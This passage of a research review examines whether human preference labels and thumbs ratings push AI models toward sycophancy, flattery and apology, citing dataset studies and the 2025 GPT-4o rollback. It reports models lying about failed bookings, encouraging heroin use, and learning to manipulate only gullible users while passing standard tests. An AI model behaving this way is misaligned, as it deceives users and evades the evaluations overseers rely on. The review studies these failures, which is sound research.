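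Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral verdict because, they explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. The 0.46-point difference between approval and disapproval in the live chat could therefore reflect gratitude for support, resentment of criticism, or both. Some of the resentment may have been fair. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and told the critical AI to treat the participant's behaviour as unjustified whatever had happened. Participants who had behaved reasonably got bad advice and were right to rate it lower. This objection applies less to the imagined disputes, because Reddit users had already judged the person to be at fault.

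In the imagined disputes, people preferred approval of behaviour that was not their own. The estimated effects on quality were, if anything, larger than in the live chat, though the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments differ too much for the comparison to mean much. The imagined disputes also suggest that an annotator told to imagine being the user, as OpenAI's instructions said to do for borderline cases, could share that user's preference for approval.

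### Small differences in existing datasets

In *ELEPHANT*, members of the same research group checked whether this preference appears in the data developers use for training. They had GPT-4o examine the preferred and rejected responses for 1,445 advice requests from three datasets and 10,000 random examples from HH-RLHF. The table shows the share of responses that displayed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
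|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirect suggestions | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's premise | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant, but Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that training on preferences rewards social sycophancy seems too strong. GPT-4o counted phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear this" as validation and "You might want to try" as indirect, and both are often just polite. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in accepting the user's premise, the behaviour most likely to leave a mistaken user uncorrected. The analysis also compared simple averages without adjusting for length, and a longer response has more room for a sympathetic sentence.

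Some of the labels didn't come from people either, because one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by AI. It probably had little influence on the result, since it supplied only 99 of the 1,404 requests in an earlier version of the analysis, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

But a small average difference can come from a larger effect on the few pairs where a behaviour appears. In HH-RLHF, 5% of preferred responses and 4% of rejected ones contained emotional validation. So at most 9% of pairs had exactly one validating response, and raters must have preferred that response in at least about 56% of those pairs. The percentage would be higher if some pairs had two validating responses. Raters may well care about validation, but it rarely decides a label in this dataset.

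### When the user is right

None of these dataset analyses separates flattery from deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, draws this distinction by defining sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a response endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Under this definition, confirming that Paris is the capital of France is not sycophantic, even if it pleases the user.

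A language model graded the responses in two stages. It first classified each claim the user made as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or religion, or impossible to verify. It then scored the response from 0 for a strong challenge to the claim to 6 for explicit validation, with softer challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation in between. The grader could then use both results to flag a response that failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged.

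The researchers tested the grader against human judgement. It agreed with the majority label from three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 examples, although those three had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. It also matched the verdicts of five experts on 92.9% of another 99 examples. The experts answered only yes or no, so this is weaker evidence that the grader is accurate on the finer 0-to-6 scale, on which the main results depend.

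Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and graded those in which the user made a claim. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers split each choice into pairs. The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, equally agreeable or less agreeable. The last column gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the more agreeable response won.

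| Dataset | Comparisons | More | Equal | Less | More agreeable response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In every dataset, the most common result was a tie, in which both responses were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, because the preferred response was more agreeable only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. When the two responses differed in agreeableness, though, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues found for their most influential features. The two teams found roughly the same preference for agreement among Anthropic's raters and differ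 mainly in how they interpret it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted the comparisons by the kind of claim the user had made and left out any group with 100 comparisons or fewer. The next table gives the margin for several kinds of claim. The margin is how much more often the more agreeable response won than lost, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
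|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own qualities | – | – | −7.7 |

Raters in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment favoured agreement by the largest margins when the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the margin was about 15 points when the user was right about their own actions or work, and only 3 when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Raters who wanted accurate answers would produce much the same pattern.

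Arena does not fit this account. Its largest margin in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Even if that group contained only slightly more than 100 comparisons, making the margin uncertain by about 13 points either way, it would still be clearly above zero. Voters may have been defending their own views. They may also have been voting against refusals, which do very badly on Arena, since a response that declines to discuss an offensive claim is less agreeable than one that goes along with it. The two responses also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may sometimes have won because it came from a better model.

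The last row comes closest to evidence about praise. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators for Community Alignment preferred the response that agreed less. The other two datasets had too few such claims to report a result. This finding is the opposite of what we would expect if raters generally liked flattery, though one result does not show that they dislike it.

Raters favoured validation more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, as we would expect if contradiction annoys such people. The effect of the stakes differed between datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin in favour of validation rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A single, stable human liking for agreement would not explain this difference.

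Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users in a dataset are mostly right, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns a reward. They did not test this by training models on the three datasets.

### From liking agreement to rewarding flattery

People tend to rate a response higher when it takes their side. This leads labels to reward flattery only if the rater is the person whose side the response takes, or identifies with that person. Many paid annotators are not that person and don't identify with them. One of OpenAI's contractors, reading a compliment meant for a customer, might well have considered it padding.

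People may feel indignant when someone insults a stranger, as Strawson thought, but it is less obvious that they feel grateful when someone flatters a stranger. If they feel only the indignation, third-party raters' labels would reflect some resentment of rude responses but little gratitude for flattering ones, while users' labels would reflect both, though nobody has tested this.

Raters may favour agreement with a claim more when the claim is their own, and the results for Arena and HH-RLHF are consistent with this. Arena's voters judge replies to their own claims, and they favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by the widest margin. The margin was much smaller among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who only played the part of a user. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, requests and models, so this is only one possible explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that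 Community Alignment may differ from Arena because its annotators judge with values more explicitly in mind, while Arena's voters just pick the response they personally prefer.

The number of labels involved is fairly small. On Arena, the more agreeable response won about 1,100 more comparisons than it lost. If the contests would otherwise have been even, about 550 voters choosing agreement for its own sake would explain the whole margin. That is about 1% of the sample, assuming the researchers drew all 50,000 examples, and in many of those cases the response would have agreed with a user who was right. By comparison, refusals of flagged requests lost in about 0.7% of the Arena comparisons that Pasch studied.

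Sycophancy in an assistant also does not reliably show that raters were flattered, because it can have causes unrelated to how raters felt. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

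To test the link more directly for praise, researchers could write two answers that are identical except that one compliments the person who made the request, then ask that person and a stranger which they prefer. If only the person who made the request prefers the answer with the compliment, gratitude is a good explanation. If the stranger prefers it too, both may simply think that a polite answer is better.

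To study how raters judge validation, researchers could borrow a method from *ELEPHANT*, in which Cheng and colleagues described the same conflict from each side and found that models told both people they had done nothing wrong in 48% of cases. Raters could imagine being one of the people in a dispute and choose between an approving and a critical response. A rater who thinks a father was right to read his daughter's messages should choose approval when imagining being the father, and criticism when imagining being the daughter who complained about it. If raters choose approval in both roles, their verdict on the dispute can't explain their choices.

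## How people judge apologies and admissions of error

Assistants often apologise when a user complains about an answer. Like a compliment, an apology may please the user without improving the answer, but an apology responds to blame. Stedtler and Leventi write that when someone steps on your foot and doesn't apologise, they mark you as someone who can be disrespected. An apology takes back the disrespect, but it doesn't make your foot hurt less. If an assistant's apology works similarly, raters could rate a response higher because they have forgiven the assistant, even if the response is no more useful.

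### The parts of an apology

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by machines and describes three functions of apologies between people. An apology comforts the injured person, shows that the offender accepts the standard they broke, and gives information about what went wrong. In the paper's example, a café server distracted by a phone spills coffee over a customer's book, then accepts the blame, expresses regret, promises to put the phone away and offers to replace the book.

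Parts of an assistant's apology can be useful even to a user who cares nothing for the assistant's feelings. A user who reads "My earlier answer was wrong" knows to discard that answer, and one who reads "I mixed up the time zones" knows what else to check. Most rating standards would count both statements as part of a response's quality. An expression of regret contains no such information, so if it raises a rating, that is better evidence that the rater's attitude toward the assistant affected the rating.

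A promise to do better is useful only if the assistant keeps it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied language models that could cooperate with each other or defect, and found that neither cooperative language nor compensation was consistently followed by better behaviour. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), people's trust in a robot falls more sharply when it breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to make amends.

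### Three styles of apology

The experiment most like preference labelling comes from Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*. They had 162 people choose between pairs of chatbot replies, and ranked the replies with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. Participants put themselves in the place of Alice, a user who catches a chatbot making a mistake. It either suggests nursing or teaching when she says she likes problem solving and teamwork, invents a citation, or gives the wrong time for a reservation. All the replies to a given mistake put it right in the same words, after one of three apologies:

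- Rote: "I'm sorry" and nothing more.
- Explanatory: "I'm sorry", followed by the cause of the mistake.
- Empathic: "I'm so sorry", followed by the harm the mistake could do.

For their purposes, Ashktorab and colleagues counted a chatbot's words as an apology if users could easily imagine them as one. This was their answer to the objection that a chatbot cannot apologise because it has no beliefs or intentions. The table shows which styles participants preferred.

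| Mistake | Ranking | Statistically significant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

The general preference for explanations is weak evidence of an attitude effect, because explanations contain information. About half of the people who chose one said they appreciated the explanation. In the career advice case, however, participants preferred the empathic apology to both alternatives, even though Alice had already implied what it acknowledged, that a biased recommendation can unfairly limit people's choices. The explanatory apology mentioned biases in the chatbot's training data, which some participants took as an excuse.

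It's unclear whether the empathic apology won by soothing anger. Participants also rated, on seven-point scales, how angry each mistake would make them and whether they would stop using the chatbot. The two ratings together averaged 3.3 for the career advice, 3.4 for the reservation and 3.7 for the citation, all below the midpoint and not significantly different from each other. But 19% of the written reactions to the career advice described it as a major error, while 40% described it as a minor one. A minority who took real offence could have influenced the result without raising the average much.

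Participants also differed in the kind of apology they preferred. Those who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies and less likely to choose rote ones. Each extra point on the seven-point enjoyment scale raised the odds of choosing an empathic apology by about 15%. People who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour preferred explanations. People who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, so the appeal of an apology does not seem to depend on believing that the chatbot has a mind. The researchers describe an ordinary logistic regression, which treats each person's five or six relevant choices as independent and so probably overstates the statistical significance of these results.

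Every reply in this experiment contained an apology, so the experiment can't show whether apologising is better than just correcting the mistake. Of those who chose the rote apology, 61% praised it for being short and direct. Unnecessary information was the most common complaint about the longer apologies, and a few people called them grovelling or patronising. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that some participants might have preferred no apology, and recommend testing this.

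### Apologising compared with saying nothing

An earlier experiment did include replies without an apology. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) had 37 people order items through five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood one word, for example by offering a hair bow instead of an archery bow, and got it right on the second try. One assistant then said nothing more about the mistake. The other four apologised, either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or put it on the company's engineers.

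Participants rated the likeability of the assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 for the one that didn't apologise (p = 0.041), a difference of about half a standard deviation. The other three apologies scored between 3.49 and 3.68, so a joke or an excuse seems to have removed the benefit. Participants were also less willing to use the assistant that seriously blamed the engineers than the one that didn't apologise (3.24 compared with 3.81).

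The good apology made the assistant more likeable than silence did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two in perceived intelligence or in satisfaction with how the assistant handled the error. Satisfaction is probably closer to what a preference label records. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The apology also explained that some words sound alike, and this explanation may account for part of its advantage in likeability.

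Blaming the engineers may have lowered willingness to use the assistant for practical reasons. Participants heard that the engineers updated the system frequently and had probably broken it the night before, and a sensible customer might avoid such a product without feeling resentment. Other research suggests that taking the blame does not always work best. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, had 193 people invest money on the advice of an AI agent that let them down. According to Mahmood and colleagues' summary, a human-like agent did better by accepting full responsibility, while a machine-like agent did better by blaming something external.

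Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, compared apologies with compensation in an experiment where 40 people shopped through a mock smart speaker that made mistakes. Participants found the assistant warmer when it apologised, but found it more competent and were more satisfied with how it handled errors when it offered compensation. Men reacted more sociably to an apologetic assistant with a feminine voice than to one with a masculine voice. Mahmood and Huang also describe an earlier study of a robot that brought the wrong drink, in which a free drink satisfied people more than an apology did. People who cared about good relations with whoever served them preferred the apology, while those who cared mainly about the service preferred the compensation.

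A chatbot rarely offers compensation, but it can make amends by fixing its mistake well. If these results carry over to chatbots, raters who want a task done will mostly choose the better fix, and an apology will matter mainly when two fixes are about equally good. An apology might matter more to people who use an assistant for company.

### When apologies fail or mislead

*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust in a robot's ability and integrity as its failures accumulate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a review with mixed results and an experiment in which no attempt at repair returned trust to its original level, though the robot may have made its next mistake too soon for trust to recover. People's reactions to a single exchange, like the one with Alice, could therefore overstate how much they would like an apology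 from an assistant that keeps getting things wrong.

How much people say they trust an agent again may also differ from how they act toward it. TU Dortmund, a German university, describes a 2026 experiment in which 261 people dealt with conversational agents that failed and then tried to regain their trust. Human-like strategies and explanations were about equally good at restoring reported trust, but explanations led more people to keep using the agent.

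Assistants also apologise when they have done nothing wrong. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged answers from 14 language models and collected 32,340 replies. About 33% of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. On factual questions, about 96% of first answers had been correct, so most challenges to them were unjustified. Across all questions, models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, which made the same criticism in harsher words.

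The 59% figure is approximate, because the language model that classified the replies agreed with a human expert only 71% of the time on whether a reply kept, softened, dropped or replaced a claim. It agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may take an apology as a sign that the model has corrected itself. Sharma and colleagues found that some assistants even admit to mistakes they have not made.

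Raters' reactions to an unneeded apology are hard to predict. Mahmood and colleagues cite research in which needless apologies between people sometimes increased trust because they showed concern. But a user who wanted a straight answer might find such an apology weak or confusing.

### Apologies in preference data

These experiments measured how much people liked an assistant or a style of apology. They do not show that raters labelling preference data favour responses with apologies, or that training has rewarded apologies. Models may apologise so often partly because they learned from human writing, in which people apologise after complaints.

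No one appears to have published a count of apologies in the chosen and rejected responses of existing datasets. The closest measurement is by Oprea and Bâra, who found that politeness and sentiment each had only a limited influence on which response people chose in HH-RLHF. But an apology is only one form of politeness, and it could strongly influence choices after a mistake without affecting the average over a whole dataset.

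Simply counting apologies in winning and losing responses would also be misleading. Refusals often begin with "I'm sorry" and rarely win on Arena, so apologies could be more common in losing responses even if raters liked them. A fairer count would include only replies to complaints and compare those that fixed the problem equally well.

### A matched test

An experiment could avoid these problems. Suppose someone asks how many days February had in 1900, the assistant says 29, and the user objects. A researcher writes three replies, all of which give the correct number, 28, and explain that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400:

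- The plain reply contains only the correct answer and the explanation.
- The admission adds "My earlier answer was wrong."
- The apology adds both that sentence and "I'm sorry about that."

Raters compare the replies with instructions to judge correctness and clarity and ignore manners. They may be right to prefer the admission to the plain reply, because the admission makes clear which answer to believe. But the apology gives no more information than the admission, so a preference between those two would suggest an attitude effect. An 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split would require nearly 800 independent judgements.

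Raters might still choose the apology because they like longer or more courteous replies. The researcher could check this with a fourth reply that replaces "I'm sorry about that" with "Thank you for checking." If raters preferred the apology to this reply too, courtesy in general would be a poor explanation. The researcher could also make the original mistake more burdensome for some raters, for example by having them redo ten minutes of work. If the apology works by softening blame, those raters should favor it by a larger margin.

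To test how raters judge an unneeded apology, a researcher could show them a conversation in which the assistant correctly says that February 1900 had 28 days and the user calls this completely false because 1900 is divisible by four. Raters would then compare two replies that both repeat the answer and explain the rule, but only one would begin "I apologise for the confusion." The researcher would have to tell raters the correct answer first, because a rater who believed it was 29 might choose the reply with the apology as a partial admission of error.

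Under the instructions, the unneeded apology is irrelevant at best, and it is a fault if it suggests that the answer has changed. If informed raters still preferred the reply with the apology, that would be stronger evidence of an attitude effect than a preference for a deserved apology would be. If they preferred the firm reply without it, they might be penalising a misleading phrase, or they might think less of an assistant that grovels. Both the user who made the challenge and a stranger should judge the replies, because only the user has just been contradicted. If only the user preferred the apology, it probably made the contradiction easier to take.

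## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of deployed assistants

People who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product are rating an assistant that has just refused, corrected or flattered them. If blame and praise affect labels at all, they should affect these ratings more than those of paid annotators. Users have no instructions to put accuracy before manners, and they can rate advice before testing it, such as how to open a locked drawer. They also rate one response on its own, without the protection of comparing it with another. Because they aren't paid to rate, the developer hears only from users who care enough to press a button.

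### Who presses the button

*Constraining Participation* (2024) describes feedback buttons as a voluntary way for users to take part in developing language models, whereas people whose writing ends up in training data take part without choosing to. But users who volunteer ratings are rarely typical of all users. Anthropic expects people to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad, which would over-represent both extremes in the data.

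Average user ratings can be badly wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system that scored 34% for quality in user feedback, against an estimated true figure of 83%. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. The 83% comes from a publication describing the same correction method, so it is not an independent check.

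Morandi and Viswanathan also simulated ratings so that they could compare estimates with a known answer. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction was off by only 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Without those figures, similar corrections were off by 22 to 33 points, because a good system with harsh raters and a mediocre one with lenient raters can produce the same counts.

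A misleading average rating harms training mainly when it misleads more about some responses than others. Suppose a plain answer and a warm answer each solve the problem for 800 of 1,000 users, and users who rate press thumbs-up if the answer worked and thumbs-down if it didn't. For each answer, 10 of the 200 users who still have the problem press thumbs-down. Only 8 satisfied users rate the plain answer, while 24 feel grateful enough to rate the warm one. The plain answer ends up with 44% positive ratings and the warm one with 71%, entirely because gratitude affected who rated.

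Nobody seems to have measured this for assistants, but Meta's experience suggests something similar. To predict which messages would get a heart, Han and colleagues counted every message without one as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that the lack of a reaction is a poor sign of dislike, because a satisfied user may do nothing and some responses are more likely than others to prompt any reaction. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since users often gave hearts to end a conversation.

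*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and pressed it at the end of the conversation, when characters tend to say thank you or good night. These users may be rating the whole conversation, but the thumbs-up is attached to the farewell message. In a small study, a model that predicted thumbs-up ranked versions of the characters much as the main reward model did. Meta's engineers still judged it unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because the characters could exploit users' rating habits. They used it only as an extra score when selecting training examples.

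### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model flatter users and, according to OpenAI, validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

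OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

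This could happen without any change in how users rate answers. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If thumbs get 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. If they get 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

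OpenAI's tests before release missed the new model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The expert testers weren't explicitly told to look for it, and some were more worried about a change in tone. A few did say that the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

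The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, such a test will record it as an improvement. User feedback was still of some use, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it recognised the problem. OpenAI does not say what kind of feedback helped. A developer would learn much more from a written complaint that the assistant now praises everything than from a thumbs-down.

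Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle changes. It promised to weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction in training.

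This is the best-known case of thumbs ratings apparently making a commercial assistant more flattering, but the evidence about the cause is thin. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that trained the same update without the thumbs signal. Sycophancy can also rise without any ratings. In Yang and colleagues' study of open models, OLMo 3 sided with the user on 81.8% of opinion questions after preference training and on 93.5% after a further stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify, the largest such rise in the study. Yang and colleagues did not study thumbs ratings, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, but it is a reason not to assume that user ratings explain every sycophantic model.

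### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

OpenAI did not release the ratings behind its claim that users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Anthropic has published an analysis of its own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in HH-RLHF.) They looked for conversations that risked "disempowering" the user in one of three ways:

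- Distorting beliefs, for example by confirming that a user's relatives are spying on them.
- Distorting value judgements, for example by declaring a user's partner toxic when the user has handed over the moral question.
- Distorting actions, for example by writing every message in a romance for the user to send word for word.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation exercise, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

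Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the share of thumbs-up depended on the kind of harm. It was well below average where users seemed to have adopted value judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own. It stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

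The fall in ratings partly results from how Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions. They often relied on the user expressing regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down. People who were content with the outcome, or who never came back to complain, would not have been identified this way, so the result doesn't show that most people who follow such advice come to dislike it.

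In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The summary includes the remark "you made me do stupid things". Among users who had adopted false beliefs, it includes thanks to Claude for "saving the day". The model wrote these remarks as illustrations, not exact quotations, but they suggest that some users hold the assistant responsible for how things turned out. A thumbs-down from a user who regrets sending a message might be a fair judgment of bad advice, but it might also reflect the self-serving bias, since the user asked for the message and chose to send it.

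It is harder to say why the risky conversations were popular. Users typically asked for a verdict or a script, and they may have rated the assistant highly because it did what they asked. Others may have felt grateful for its support or believed what it told them, as in the experiments on sycophantic advice. The risky conversations may also have been rated higher because reassurance is easier to provide than, for example, working code, and a user whose code won't run has an obvious reason to press thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within different subject areas, which makes this explanation less likely, but they had no ratings of a safer reply to the same person. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked.

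Selection also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Claude's behaviour or its users may have changed. But if newer models make fewer basic mistakes, users will also complain less about those mistakes, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. A developer that trains on each month's ratings could then give emotional conversations increasing influence, even if they were no more common among users in general.

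### A preference model on similar requests

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether a preference model, or reward model, would also favour risky responses. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations meant to elicit such responses and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. They then sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the one that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest. That preference model had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses.

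Choosing the response that the preference model scored highest out of 32 produced risky responses about as often as choosing one at random. In some cases, though, the model clearly favoured risky responses. In one, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". A response that ordered the user to stop and eat scored 0.84, while one that recommended eating but added that the user knew their own situation better scored −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that raters would choose the first response about 73% of the time.

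Those raters would not obviously be wrong. The user asked for a decision about lunch, and the first response gave one. The language model that graded the responses counted that response as risky, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this grader was noisy. It sometimes graded responses with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". A preference model might therefore look indifferent to risk only because it ignored such polite phrases.

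Users rated risky conversations more favourably, but the preference model did not favour risky responses. This is consistent with the idea that users' reactions affect thumbs ratings more than other training signals, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish it. The ratings came from real conversations on different topics, whereas the preference model compared responses to the same invented request. Users who want validation might rate almost any sympathetic reply highly, so risky conversations could score well even if those users did not prefer the risky reply to a safer one.

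The preference model's training may also have offset a bias in its human labels. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often use synthetic data based on written principles alongside human feedback, but they do not report what data this model was trained on. A fairer comparison would train one reward model on users' thumbs ratings and another on paid annotators' choices, and use both to score the same responses to the same 360 requests. If only the model trained on thumbs ratings favoured the risky responses, the source of the labels would be a good explanation.

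### Training on simulated users

An older experiment tested what could happen if a developer trained on such ratings without safeguards. Williams and colleagues (2024) had language models play users who talked to a chatbot and then rated it. Depending on the setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people on whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or answered political questions. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated sixteenth, trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the process.

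Harmful behaviour increased sharply in all four settings. The chatbot therapist encouraged heroin use, and the booking assistant told customers that failed bookings had gone through. Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users independent-minded and the rest gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to manipulate those users while behaving normally with nearly everyone else.

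The attitude effect can matter even when it comes from a minority of users, because a chatbot can treat those users differently. A user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, so a chatbot that can recognise people who reward flattery can flatter only them. If it had to treat everyone alike, the majority's ratings would usually outweigh the minority's. Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model generally has no information about who will rate its response.

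Common precautions worked poorly in the simulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little change in several settings, and on advice about harmful actions the sycophancy score fell while the chatbot's behaviour got worse. Adding training data that rewarded harmless answers rarely helped much. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk customers out of travelling.

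These were small models by current standards, and the researchers built the weakness into the users. Few real people would give a thumbs-up to a therapist who recommended heroin. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify and exploit users who reward bad behaviour, but it can't show how common such users are or how harmful the behaviour they reward would be. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists later work with a related result, in which a model became broadly dishonest after training on its own conversations with users, 10% of whom were biased. Its scores on standard tests of ability did not change.

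Meta's test with real users had much milder results. When Han and colleagues trained an assistant partly to earn hearts, it became more cheerful and quicker to say goodbye. Unlike Williams and colleagues, they also used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and they reported no manipulation of particular users. But they looked for changes mainly by reading examples and measuring how positive the responses sounded, and they acknowledged that this could miss subtler changes. These methods could easily have missed a habit of flattering one user in fifty.

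## What reward models learn from these labels, and how training enlarges it

Most of the leanings researchers have found in preference labels are modest, such as the 59% win rate of the more agreeable response in HH-RLHF and on Arena. A modest leaning could still have a large effect on an assistant, depending on what the reward model learns from the labels and how hard the developer then trains the assistant to maximize its scores.

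### How a small leaning grows

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one includes a compliment, and they choose the one with the compliment 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly will score that answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Suppose also that the assistant currently includes a compliment in 10% of its answers.

RLHF then looks for the best trade-off between high scores and the KL penalty, whose strength is β. The ideal solution has a simple form:

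new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 10:90 to about 74:90, so about 45% of answers now contain a compliment. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with a compliment |
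|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

The raters are the same in every row. In the last row, the assistant includes a compliment in 86% of its answers, although 45% of raters preferred the answer without one.

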